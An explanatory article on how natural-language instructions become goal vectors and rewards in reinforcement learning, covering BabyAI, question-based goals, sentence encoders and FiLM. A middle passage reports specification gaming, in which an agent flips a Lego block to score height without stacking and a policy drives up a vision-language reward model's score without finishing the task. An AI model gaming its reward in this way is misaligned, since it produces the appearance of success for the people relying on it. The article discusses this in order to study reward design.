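# Natural-language goals in reinforcement learning: how sentences and predicates become training signals

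## What an agent needs before it can learn from a sentence

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Language-conditioned reinforcement learning adds an instruction in words. The same agent may get "open the drawer" in one attempt and "pick up the cup" in the next, and it has to learn a single way of choosing actions that works for both. Learning algorithms work on numbers, so the instruction has to be turned into numbers twice, once as an input that the agent's behaviour can depend on and once as a test of whether the agent has carried it out.

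Blocks on a table have been a test bed for instructions in English since the early 1970s. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, described the system that became known as SHRDLU, which combined a complete grammatical analysis of each sentence with a hand-built model of what a simple robot would know about toy objects. In one dialogue, reproduced on the page *SHRDLU the Robot*, Winograd types "Pick up a big red block" while a green cube is sitting on top of that block. Later systems still translated sentences into a logical language, but they learned part of the translation. As Tellex, Gopalan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robots That Use Language*, a parser might turn "red block" into the expression λx. block(x) ∧ red(x), which is true of anything that is both a block and red, and the robot then searches its model of the world for a match.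 Connecting words to things in this way is called grounding. Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017), in *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the logical language with a single neural network that took in the text and a raw image of a table of blocks and output moves. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, called this a common approach. The large vision-language-action models that now drive many robots descend from it, and they go straight from camera image and instruction to motion.

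### From one reward to many goals

The standard formalism divides time into steps. At step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$ of the environment and picks an action $a_t$; the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is the thing that training changes. Training aims to maximise the expected discounted return

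$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes late rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.98$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 50 steps is worth about 0.36 at the start, and after 100 steps about 0.13, so a policy that finishes sooner scores higher. The agent normally has no access to the function $r$ itself. It sees only the rewards for the steps it actually takes.

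One reward function describes one task. To cover many, researchers let both the policy and the reward depend on a goal $g$. The policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, the reward becomes $r(s, a, g)$, and the objective, in the form that Liu, Zhu and Zhang (2022) give in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, is an average over goals drawn from a distribution $p_g$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\,g \sim p_g,\; a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t, g)}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, g)\Big].$$

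Because the score is averaged over goals, a policy that does one task perfectly and ignores the others scores badly unless $p_g$ favours that task. Goals in the same environment have a lot in common (reaching for a block is much the same whatever happens to it afterwards), so a single network can apply what it learns from one goal to others.

For language one can simply write a sentence $l$ where $g$ stood, as Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) do in *DAIL*, with a reward $r(s, a, l)$ and a policy $\pi(\cdot \mid s, l)$. The notation is correct, and it hides most of the work. A more revealing definition comes from Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of agents that set their own goals. They define a goal as a pair

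$$g = (z_g, R_g).$$

The policy receives the goal vector $z_g$ along with the state. The goal-achievement function $R_g$ measures whether, or how far, the agent has met the goal, and its output serves as the reward.

When goals are positions in space, the goal vector $z_g$ and the goal-achievement function $R_g$ are both easy to define. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to move a box to a target point. The goal vector was the target's three coordinates, and the goal-achievement function checked whether the box lay within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of them. A sentence such as "put the red block on the green block" has no coordinates to compare with the box's position, so somebody has to build a language encoder that produces $z_g$ and program or train $R_g$ separately. Different people may build the two and make different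 mistakes.

### Three blocks and a sparse reward

The setting for that sentence comes from *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020). A simulated robot arm stands over a table with three blocks, here red, green and blue. Each action consists of four numbers, three that set the gripper's velocity and one that opens or closes it. The state contains the positions, angles and velocities of the gripper and of every block. To follow a sentence about the blocks, the agent therefore has to produce a series of small motor commands, none of which corresponds to a word like "put" or "on".

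The sentence also leaves most details of the final state unspecified. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) points out that an agent can bring a red block "close to" a blue one in infinitely many ways, and the same is true of "on". The stack can be anywhere on the table, at any angle, and so can the blue block. The goal is therefore a set of states, and $R_g$ has to define which states belong to it. The simplest choice is a function that returns 1 when the red block rests on the green block and 0 otherwise.

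This reward is sparse, meaning it stays at zero until the agent meets the goal. To earn its first 1, an untrained arm making random movements would have to reach the red block, grip it, lift it, carry it over the green block, and let go without knocking anything over. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, tried nearly the same task, with two Lego bricks and 7.5 simulated seconds per attempt. Their agent learned nothing when they rewarded only the finished stack, even if some attempts started with the brick already in the gripper. It did learn, within a million steps, when they started attempts at random points along the path of an already successful controller.

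Other groups have needed similar help. Andrychowicz and colleagues at first could not train an agent to pick up a box and place it in the air unless half of the attempts began with the box in the gripper. They later found that putting some of the targets on the table was enough. After a period of unaided exploration, Akakzia and colleagues began 21% of attempts with a stack of two blocks on the table and 9% with a stack of three, and they put a block in the gripper in half of all attempts. They removed these aids for testing. Success rates for stacking by reinforcement learning are hard to compare without knowing the starting conditions.

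One remedy is to reward progress, for instance by increasing the reward as the red block nears the green one. Liu and colleagues warn that distance rewards can trap an agent wherever it must first move away from the goal to reach it. Stacking requires such a move when the red block is pressed against the side of the green one, because the red block is already very close but has to go up and away before it can come down on top.

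Sparse reward causes a second problem when the goals are sentences. Until the agent first succeeds, its reward is zero whether the goal is "put the red block on the green block" or "put the blue block on the red block". A language encoder trained only on that reward has no data for learning to tell the two sentences apart.

### How each half goes wrong

Suppose the encoder produces nearly the same vector for "put the red block on the green block" and "put the green block on the red block", which contain the same words. Even if the goal-achievement function is always correct, the policy gets nearly the same input in both cases but is rewarded for opposite stacks. At best, it learns a compromise between the two goals.

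As an extreme case, Xie and colleagues replaced sentences with arbitrary ID numbers in a small grid world with ten goal positions. Each ID stood for one of the positions, but the agent was not told which. They trained a standard algorithm on 1,024 random trajectories. With fewer than about 16 instructions, the agent usually reached the right place. Success fell steeply as the number of instructions rose towards 512, and doubling the size of the network did not fix this. Part of the problem is a shortage of data, since 512 instructions leave only two trajectories for each. But the shortage does so much damage because nothing about one ID number shows that another means the same place. A better goal vector would let the agent use what it learned from one instruction to follow the other.

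What happens if the goal vector carries no information at all? That depends on the scene. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a vision-language-action model with the instruction blanked out and tested it on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. On the part where one scene goes with several possible tasks, success was 9.8%, against 97.4% for the same model with instructions. On the part that varies the objects, where the scene gives the task away, it was 99.6%, against 98.8%. Their explanation is a short piece of information theory. Write $v$ for the scene, $\ell$ for the instruction, $a$ for the action, $H$ for uncertainty and $I$ for shared information; then

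$$I(a; \ell \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

Once the scene is known, seeing the action can't remove more uncertainty about the instruction than the scene left. So an action can depend on the instruction only to the extent that the scene leaves the instruction uncertain. If each scene in the training data comes with a single instruction, no uncertainty is left, and a policy can ignore language without doing any worse on that data.

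The three blocks are a fairer test than many robot benchmarks in this respect. Six sentences of the form "put the X block on the Y block" are possible from the same starting table, so the uncertainty is about 2.6 bits if all six are equally likely. A policy that ignores the sentence can still build a tower of three, which satisfies two of the six, so the success rate to beat is one in three.

A policy can receive the sentence as input and still fail to use it. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports a policy that makes almost the same movement towards a bottle of salad dressing when the instruction is replaced with "xxx". In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a single policy given unreadable instructions succeeded 10% of the time when only the instruction identified the task, and 100% of the time when the objects identified it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*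 (2026) finds more mixed results for two newer models. They are fairly insensitive to abstract rephrasing, which is desirable, but also to the mention of objects that are not there, which is not. Empty instructions and directional words affect them strongly. Models of this type learn mainly by imitating human demonstrations rather than from a reward function, so these results only show how policies use the sentence as input.

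Errors in the goal-achievement function produce an agent that performs the wrong task well. The best-known case is Popov and colleagues' Lego task. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe the aim as stacking a red block on a blue one, with a reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised that face without any stacking. Popov and colleagues attribute the flipping to a grasping reward that used the wrong reference point on the brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, a fuller test would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. It is easy to omit one of these conditions. The problem remains when a pretrained model is the judge. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the reward assigned by a vision-language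 model kept rising through training, but the policy never completed the assembly task.

When the reward model scores too low, its failures are harder to tell apart from those of the sentence encoder. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that pulled a drawer open and got 2 out of 5 from the model scoring it. With enough misjudgements like this, the agent learns very little, much like an agent with a useless goal vector. *SOLE-R1* (2026) compares success as scored by the reward model with true success. If scored success is high and true success is low, the agent is exploiting the reward. If both are low, the signal may be too weak to learn from, but the encoder could also be at fault. Training on only one sentence can help separate these causes because it keeps the goal vector constant. If learning still fails, the cause lies in the reward, exploration, or the learning algorithm.

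### Which language counts as a goal

Not all text an agent receives needs these two halves. Luketina and colleagues separate language-conditional learning, where language is part of the task itself, from language-assisted learning, where the agent could solve the task without the text but may learn faster with it. "Put the red block on the green block" is language-conditional, while "Grip a block by its sides before lifting" would be language-assisted.

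The reward function's inputs usually determine whether a task depends on language. In Xie and colleagues' formulation, the reward takes a state, an action and a sentence, and is undefined without the sentence. *Select-to-Act* (2026) gives its agent a set of written tips, each useful at some stage of the task, but its reward takes only a state and an action, so removing the tips leaves the task unchanged. Luketina and colleagues add that tasks that require language overlap with those where it only helps. For example, an agent can often do without the full text of a step-by-step instruction but still learn faster if each completed step earns a small extra reward.

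When language defines the task, Liu and colleagues' survey lists three forms the goal can take. Most often it is an instruction with a verb and an object, such as "go to blue torch". It can also be a question about the scene, such as whether there is a cyan sphere to the right of a red ball, or a predicate from a predefined set, such as "close" or "above". For the three blocks, these would be "put the red block on the green block", "is the red block on the green block?", and above(red, green). A program can test a predicate in any state, but someone has to choose the set of predicates in advance. A question goal is achieved when the answer is "yes", which requires something that can answer the question. An instruction is the easiest form for a person to write, but it doesn't include a way to test whether the goal has been achieved.

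## Writing the goals as instructions or questions

Designers usually make up for the missing test by generating the instructions themselves. With 3 verbs, 4 colours and 5 objects, a template such as "[verb] the [colour] [object]" yields 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 instructions. The program that fills in the template records the words used, so for "lift the red cup" it can look up the red cup in the simulator and check whether the cup has left the table. One short test per verb covers all 60 instructions without any human labelling.

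A sixth object would add one word and 12 instructions. Five well-chosen instructions can show an agent all 12 words, leaving 55 to test whether it learned the words or just those five instructions. Handling new combinations of familiar words is called compositional generalisation. Luketina and colleagues found that most of the work they surveyed used template language because it made data easy to acquire and kept the problems manageable. They add that human-written instructions were not standard in reinforcement learning because the algorithms need so much data. Templates can generate an instruction for every attempt, even when an agent learns from a million of them.

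Templates can produce more sentences than goals. The six sentences of the form "put the X block on the Y block" express six different goals, but allowing "place" and "stack" as well as "put" makes 18 sentences for the same six goals. "Put the X block next to the Y block" adds six sentences but only three goals, since red next to green is the same arrangement as green next to red. Templates also produce nonsense, such as "put the red block on the red block", unless the designer rules it out.

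Extra wordings still help policies handle new phrasings. *In-Context VLA* (2026) varied the number of templates used to phrase each piece of spatial information in a robot policy's training data from 1 to 48. A few templates were enough for near-maximal success on the original wording, but success on new wordings kept improving up to about 24 templates. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that policies trained on one fixed string per task can succeed much less often when someone rephrases it.

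### The grammar of BabyAI

The standard template language is that of BabyAI, a grid world of rooms containing doors, keys, balls and boxes. Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020), in *BabyAI 1.1*, describe two measures for agents trained there: how often they carry out an instruction, and how many episodes or demonstrations they need to learn. The grammar has three layers:

- A description consists of "a" or "the", an optional colour (one of six), an object type, and an optional location such as "on your left" or "behind you" (one of four).
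- A clause is "go to" any object, "pick up" anything but a door, "open" a door, or "put" anything but a door "next to" any object.
- A sentence is one clause or two joined by "and". Two such units can then be joined by "then" or "after you".

Each object type has 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 descriptions, counting "no colour" and "no location" as options. That gives 280 "go to" clauses, 210 "pick up", 70 "open" and 210 × 280 = 58,800 "put next to", or 59,360 in all. Joining clauses with "and" raises the total to about 3.5 billion, and linking two of the results in either order raises it to about 2.5 × 10¹⁹, all from some thirty words. Very few of these sentences fit any particular room. Even the article depends on the scene, because "the" is used when only one object matches the description and "a" when several do.

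About 99% of the single clauses are of the "put next to" kind, which is also the hardest. On BabyAI tasks outside its training distribution, Xie and colleagues' method succeeded on 99.0% of "open" tasks, 91.3% of "go to", 87.6% of "pick up" and 49.1% of "put next to". The five methods they compared it with succeeded on between 11% and 28% of "put next to" tasks. These figures don't show how much of the difficulty comes from language. "Put the yellow key next to a green ball" contains two descriptions to resolve, compared with one in "go to the yellow key", but it also takes more steps. "Put the red block on the green block" is harder in both ways too.

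BabyAI is still in regular use. *Minari* (2026), a collection of reinforcement learning datasets, includes 170 that together cover every BabyAI level. Each has 1,000 episodes produced by a hand-written program that can solve every level. *From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026) uses BabyAI's instructions to train language-model agents by reinforcement learning.

### A question that the agent has to make true

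*Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) uses questions as goals. In the simpler version of its simulated environment, the agent moves five coloured balls around a surface, one push at a time. A typical goal is "There is a green sphere; are there any rubber cyan balls behind it?" The agent keeps pushing until the answer is yes.

The goals come from an adapted version of the question generator for *CLEVR*, a dataset of questions about pictures of simple solids. CLEVR stores every question both as an English sentence and as a program, so each goal comes with a program that can test whether it has been met. For the question "Are there any rubber cyan balls behind the green sphere?", the program would find the green sphere, collect whatever is behind it, keep the rubber cyan balls, and return "yes" if any are left.

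Jiang and colleagues assume that two functions are available during training. $\Psi(s, g)$ returns 1 if sentence $g$ holds in state $s$ and 0 if it does not, which makes it the goal-achievement function. To make sure that the agent's own action earned the reward, they can pay only for the step that turns the answer from no to yes:

$$R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Psi(s_{t+1}, g) = 1 \text{ and } \Psi(s_t, g) = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

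The other function, $\Omega(s)$, returns the sentences that describe a state. It lets the agent learn from failed attempts by storing them under a sentence that did come true. The training procedure also draws new goals from $\Omega$, picking sentences that are still false. In practice, then, $\Omega$ returns sentences that could be said about the scene, and $\Psi$ checks which are true. A person could provide both functions, or an image-captioning model could serve as $\Omega$ and a question-answering model as $\Psi$. In the experiments, both were programs with access to the exact positions of the balls.

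Those programs need a definition of "behind". If $p_i$ is the position of the green sphere, $p_j$ that of the cyan one, and $d$ a fixed direction that counts as backwards, the cyan sphere is behind the green one when

$$\lVert p_j - p_i \rVert \le r_{\max} \quad\text{and}\quad \angle(p_j - p_i,\, d) < \beta_{\max}.$$

A ball directly behind the green one but slightly too far away doesn't count. The definition also doesn't suit someone on the other side of the table, for whom "behind" points the other way. The agent learns the designer's two thresholds, regardless of what the user meant. The instruction "Put the cyan ball behind the green one" is just as vague, but the vagueness is easier to overlook because people can write the sentence long before anyone writes the test.

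A question also leaves open how the agent makes the answer yes. The agent can push the cyan ball behind the green one or move the green ball in front of the cyan one. If the question uses "any", any rubber cyan ball will do. This freedom is useful if the user cares only about the final arrangement. But if the green block is holding down a stack of papers, the user may want it to stay put. The instruction "put the red block on the green block" at least indicates which block should move, although a test that looks only at the final state can't detect which one did.

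### Sentences as commands between two policies

Jiang and colleagues wanted goals written in language mainly so that one policy could instruct another. The lower policy pushes balls to carry out a sentence it is given. The upper policy observes the scene and picks that sentence from a list of 80 (240 in a version with more varied objects). The lower policy works on it for five steps before the upper one picks again. They trained the lower policy first, on single sentences, and reused it for several larger tasks.

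One of these tasks is to satisfy ten sentences at once, with a reward of −10 at every step until all ten hold. The sentences are redundant and express only six different facts. For example, "purple ball to the left of cyan ball" appears twice, and "cyan ball to the right of purple ball", which means the same thing, appears once. The other two tasks are to line the balls up by colour and to gather four of them around a fifth.

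The two-level agent solved all three tasks. A standard single-level agent solved two when it received the positions of the balls, and none when it received images. Two earlier hierarchical methods learned no reasonable policy for any of them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not quite even, because their lower policy had learned from $\Psi$ and $\Omega$ beforehand, while one of the rival methods had to learn its own subtasks from the sparse reward. The upper policy treated the 80 sentences as unrelated actions, so any benefit from their structure had to come through the lower policy.

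### How much the structure of a sentence helps

To measure that benefit, Jiang and colleagues replaced the sentences with other codes that had the same meaning. They expanded 600 instructions to more than 10,000 using paraphrases and synonyms. The lower policy processed each instruction with a GRU, a small network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary. The researchers scored each policy by how many instructions it completed in a 100-step episode.

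One alternative was a one-hot code, which gives every instruction its own slot in a long vector and so doesn't represent similarity between instructions. With 600 slots, it did as well as language or better. Performance fell quickly when each instruction was given 4, 10 and finally 20 interchangeable slots to imitate synonyms, even though the number of different goals stayed the same. With sentences, adding paraphrases improved performance. Another alternative, a bag of words, records how often each word occurs but not word order. It learned faster than the GRU at first but levelled off at about 8 instructions per episode.

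The last alternative was a vector from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress each sentence and reconstruct it. It reconstructed the sentences perfectly, so the vector contained all the information in each sentence, but not in a form that mirrored its words. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the GRU on two kinds of unfamiliar instruction. For one, they held back a random 30% of the 600 instructions. For the other, they trained only on sentences without "red" in the first half and tested on sentences that had it there.

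| Instructions completed per episode | Random split: training | Random split: held out | "Red" split: training | "Red" split: held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence through GRU | 21.50 | 21.49 | 20.09 | 8.13 |
| Autoencoder vector | 6.26 | 5.78 | 7.54 | 0.76 |
| Random baseline | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The policy that read sentences showed no drop from its training performance on the random split. On the "red" split it kept about 40% of that performance, while the policy given the autoencoder vector kept 10%. Training sentences could contain "red" in their second half but never in their first, so the policy had to apply a familiar word in a new position. Some of its 8.13 score on the "red" split may be luck, because a policy that understood everything except which ball the first half referred to would have only four balls to choose from and would sometimes pick the right one.

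The comparison supports a slightly weaker claim than Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that compositionality is critical for learning. The GRU learned its summaries together with the policy, to help push balls, whereas the autoencoder learned to reproduce text. Either the joint training or the different objective could account for part of the gap. Jiang and colleagues also found that the autoencoder's vectors worked less well with dropout, a common way to regularise a network, so the size of the gap depends on how one builds the alternative. The one-hot result is cleaner because the code had its own trainable network and only the number of slots changed.

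### Rewarding the answer instead

Questions can also define a task in which the agent has to find out the answer rather than change it. In *Embodied Question Answering*, Das, Datta and colleagues (2017) placed an agent at a random spot in a simulated house and asked it questions such as "What color is the car?" The agent had to find the car, stop, and choose one of 172 possible answers. Luketina and colleagues considered such tasks very close to instruction following, since picking from a short list of answers is much like picking a final action. But the reward is different. If the red block is lying on the table and the question is "is the red block on the green block?", Jiang and colleagues' agent would have to build the stack, while an agent rewarded for the correct answer can say "no" and stop.

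Das and colleagues also generated their questions from templates with programs attached. "What room is the [object] located in?" becomes three operations: select all objects, keep those that occur only once in the house, and query the location of each. The second step prevents ambiguity, because a question about "the air conditioner" has no single right answer in a house with two. They also removed questions that an agent could answer by learning the usual answer, such as where the refrigerator is, if it is nearly always in the kitchen. To do this, they computed the entropy of each question's answers across houses (a measure of how unpredictable the answers are) and dropped any question that scored below half of the maximum.

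The agent first learned to imitate shortest paths, and then its navigation was fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. It received a reward of 5 for stopping and answering correctly, plus 0.005 times the distance each forward step took it towards the object. Ten metres of progress therefore earned one hundredth of the reward for a correct answer. The answers depended little on where the agent went. When it started 50 actions away from the object, the correct answer's average rank in its list of guesses was 3.22 with the fine-tuned navigator, 3.31 with a navigator that never received the question, and 3.21 with the shortest path to the object.

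A model can answer questions about a route better than chance without seeing it. In *Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model tried to steer through simulated houses to a target object, then answered multiple-choice questions about things along the way. In 200 episodes it never reached the target and travelled about a metre on average, yet it answered 45.5% of the questions correctly. It scored 45.4% when given only the question, the choices and the name of the target room, with no images. Guessing would give 33%. With images from the correct route it scored 57.4%, so the images did contain useful information. The study did not train the model on these answers, but a reward based on them would have been almost as high if the model had stayed put.

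Their audit also found a subtler shortcut. For questions about how many rooms the route had passed through, they gave the model the relevant images, and the number of images often equalled the number of rooms, so counting images gives the right answer 59.5% of the time. Open-ended answers, as in the benchmark *ReEXplore* (2025) uses, remove the multiple-choice clues, but another language model then has to judge whether the answer is right.

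### Describing what is valuable

Instructions and yes-or-no questions both specify something for the agent to bring about. A person could instead describe what makes an outcome good and leave the choice to the agent. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares such descriptions with instructions in a mushroom-picking game. Each mushroom has a colour and a pattern, and its reward is the sum of those two features' values. An instruction names a mushroom to pick, such as the spotted red one, while a description gives the value of one feature, such as −2 for blue.

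Which is more helpful depends on how many choices the listener will make before getting more advice. Sumers and colleagues call this number the horizon, $H$. The listener faces one patch of mushrooms that the speaker can see, then $H - 1$ patches that the speaker can't, so the average value of an utterance is

$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}.$$

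At a horizon of $H = 1$, only the visible patch matters, and an instruction that names its best mushroom gets the highest possible reward. But the next patch may not contain that mushroom, and then a listener who takes the instruction literally has to pick at random. A description such as "blue is bad" helps in every patch with a blue mushroom. In simulations, instructions did better at short horizons and descriptions at longer ones. People seem to sense this. Of 99 participants who advised imaginary tourists, 96 used both forms, preferring instructions when the tourist would visit one patch and descriptions when the tourist would visit more.

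Listeners can misread both instructions and descriptions. A listener who reads too much into the instruction "pick the spotted red one" may conclude that spots and redness are always good, when that option was merely the best of three poor ones. Listeners can also read too little into a description and miss most of its information. Sumers and colleagues built a listener that estimates the speaker's horizon from the kind of utterance and infers the values that would explain it. Its average reward on future patches was 0.94, compared with 0.79 for a literal listener and 0.83 and 0.91 for two listeners that assumed a fixed horizon.

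For the robot arm, a description might be "towers are good, and red on top is better". Unlike the instruction "put the red block on the green block", this would still be useful if someone took the green block away. But it doesn't specify when the task is finished, and the arm must work out how much a taller tower is worth compared with a red top. The mushroom pickers had an easier task because Sumers and colleagues assumed that they already knew what every word referred to and could collect their reward in a single step.

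## Encoding a sentence as a goal vector

Unlike the mushroom pickers, who already knew what "red" and "spotted" referred to, a policy network starts without any such knowledge. Designers have mostly used three kinds of language encoder to produce its goal vector: a one-hot code for each instruction, a recurrent encoder trained together with the policy, and an encoder pretrained on large amounts of text.

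These encoders differ mainly in where their training signal comes from. A neural network learns by computing a loss, a number that falls as its output improves, and using the gradient of that loss to determine which way to adjust each parameter. Any part of the encoder that the gradient doesn't reach stays unchanged.

### One slot per instruction

For the six sentences of the form "put the X block on the Y block", a one-hot code has six slots. The code for sentence number $i$, written $e_i$, has a 1 in slot $i$ and 0 everywhere else. The network multiplies it by a matrix $W$ of trainable numbers,

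$$z = W e_i,$$

which simply picks out column $i$ of the matrix. Each column is therefore the goal vector of one sentence. If $L$ is the loss, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\, e_i^{\top},$$

and this is zero outside column $i$. An attempt at "put the red block on the green block" changes the goal vector for that sentence and no other, not even the one for "put the red block on the blue block", which begins with the same grasp. The rest of the policy is shared, so the arm needn't relearn how to grip a block six times. But it does have to find out separately, for each sentence, which block to grip.

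A seventh sentence would need a new column of untrained numbers. But all six codes are equally far apart, so the encoder never gives two instructions nearly the same code.

### Reading the words in order

A recurrent encoder stores a vector for each word instead of each sentence. The six sentences need only seven: "put", "the", "red", "green", "blue", "block" and "on". A GRU reads them one at a time and updates a running summary $h$. If $x_t$ is the vector of word number $t$, the update is

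$$u_t = \sigma(W_u x_t + U_u h_{t-1}), \qquad r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1}),$$

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\big(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1})\big), \qquad h_t = (1-u_t)\odot h_{t-1} + u_t \odot \tilde h_t.$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The numbers in $u_t$ determine how much of the old summary to replace, and those in $r_t$ determine how much of it to use in computing the replacement. After eight words, $h_8$ is the goal vector. The GRU processes "green" when "red" is already in the summary, so it can produce a different vector for "put the green block on the red block". Averaging the word vectors would give both sentences the same vector, because an average doesn't depend on word order.

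In *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017) trained the GRU using only the reinforcement learning algorithm's loss. The gradient runs from the action probabilities back through the policy to the final summary, then through every step of the GRU to the word vectors. "Red" occurs in four of the six block sentences, so attempts at any of those four adjust its vector.

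When the reward is sparse, this gradient carries little information at first. *LANCON-LEARN* (Silva, Moorman and colleagues, 2021) adds a second loss, which trains a small extra network to identify the agent's current goal from the state and the goal vector. This loss produces a useful gradient even when an attempt gets no reward, because the correct answer is always available from the training program, which assigned the goal. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, the success rate was 38.1% with the extra loss and 16% without it. Some agents, such as IMAGINE, which invents its own goals, instead train the encoder together with a reward model.

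### Starting from text

A pretrained encoder begins with vectors that reflect how people use words. In the simplest version, each word has one fixed vector, and words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. *Pre-trained Word Embeddings for Goal-conditional Transfer Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Hutsebaut-Buysse, Mets and Latré, 2020) used such 300-number vectors as goals for an agent that had to find objects in a simulated flat. With four target objects, the word vectors worked about as well as a one-hot code.

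The word vectors became more useful when the agent had to find something new, a bathtub. It compared "bathtub" with the names of the four objects it could already find, using the cosine similarity

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The closest was "shower". While exploring, the agent then took some of its actions from what it would have done to reach the shower, which is in the same room. In preliminary results from three runs, the shower was the most helpful of the old goals, with the toilet close behind. Borrowing from "bed" or "toaster" led the agent to the wrong room, and it learned more slowly than with no help at all.

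This kind of similarity could cause problems with the blocks. "Red" and "green" occur in much the same contexts, so their vectors are likely to be close together, but the arm has to treat red and green blocks differently.

Newer encoders such as BERT compute each word's vector from the whole sentence, so "red" can have one vector when it describes the block to move and another when it describes the block underneath. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) averaged BERT's output into a goal vector of 768 numbers. They kept BERT frozen, so training changed only the layers after it. They expected that the very large number of updates needed to learn a complex policy would make BERT overfit to the template sentences.

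Their agent learned to follow instructions such as "put a mug on the tray" in a simulated room. On the training instructions, it succeeded 99% of the time with BERT and 98% with a small transformer trained from scratch. When a synonym replaced the name of the object to be moved, such as "cup" for "mug", it succeeded 94% of the time with BERT and 30% with the small transformer. With synonyms for both nouns, the rates fell to 57% and 10%, while putting a random object in a random place succeeded 17% of the time. Freezing BERT therefore did not reduce success on familiar words here, and the pretrained vectors accounted for most of the success on new ones.

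### How the vector enters the policy

The simplest method is to append the goal vector $z$ to the image features $x$. The next layer then computes

$$W\begin{bmatrix} x \\ z \end{bmatrix} + b = W_x x + (W_z z + b).$$

In this layer, the amount the sentence adds to each unit does not depend on the image. For "red" to give red things in the image more influence, later layers have to learn to combine the sentence with the image.

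Gated attention does the combining directly. A convolutional network turns the image into a stack of channels, each of which is a grid showing how strongly some visual pattern is present at each position. Chaplot and colleagues compute one weight between 0 and 1 for each channel $c$ and multiply the whole grid by it:

$$a = \sigma(W_a z + b_a), \qquad x'_{c,i,j} = a_c\, x_{c,i,j}.$$

FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation, comes from Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*. It computes two numbers per channel from the sentence, a scale $\gamma_c$ and a shift $\beta_c$, neither of them limited to a fixed range:

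$$x'_{c,i,j} = \gamma_c\, x_{c,i,j} + \beta_c.$$

Suppose there are three channels, which respond to red, green and blue. For "put the red block on the green block", let the gating layer output 2.2, 0 and −2.2, which $\sigma$ turns into weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. For FiLM, let the scales be 2, 1 and 0 and the shifts −0.5, −0.5 and 0, followed by a ReLU, a standard step that replaces negative numbers with zero. At the position of the red block, the red channel then goes from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under gating and to 2 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.3 under FiLM. The full results, with the channels in the order red, green, blue, are:

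| Position in the image | Original features | After gated attention | After FiLM and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red block | 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.81, 0.05, 0.00 | 1.3, 0, 0 |
| Green block | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.09, 0.40, 0.01 | 0, 0.3, 0 |
| Blue block | 0.0, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.00, 0.10, 0.09 | 0, 0, 0 |

Gating leaves a faint trace of the blue block because $\sigma$ never outputs a weight of exactly zero. FiLM can remove the block completely, and its shift acts as a threshold that filters out faint signals.

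The reversed sentence, "put the green block on the red block", mentions the same two colours. If the gates opened equally for every colour mentioned, the policy would get the same input for both sentences. The example avoids this by giving the block to move a weight of 0.9 and the block underneath a weight of 0.5, which the reversed sentence would swap. A real network has to learn a code like this by itself.

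Chaplot and colleagues compared gating with appending in a 3D environment based on the video game Doom, using instructions such as "Go to the green torch" and five objects per episode. When all the objects stood in a row in front of the agent, both methods succeeded every time on the training instructions. When the agent and objects started at random positions, gating succeeded 83% of the time on those instructions and appending 24%. On new combinations of familiar words, gating succeeded 73% of the time and appending 12%. In *ACTRCE*, Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019) reran the gated agent with a limited computing budget, and it succeeded 73% of the time on training instructions and 71% on new combinations. Some of the 64 gates had recognisable functions. One opened for "armor" and another for "pillar", but no object-type gate opened consistently for "object", which fits any type.

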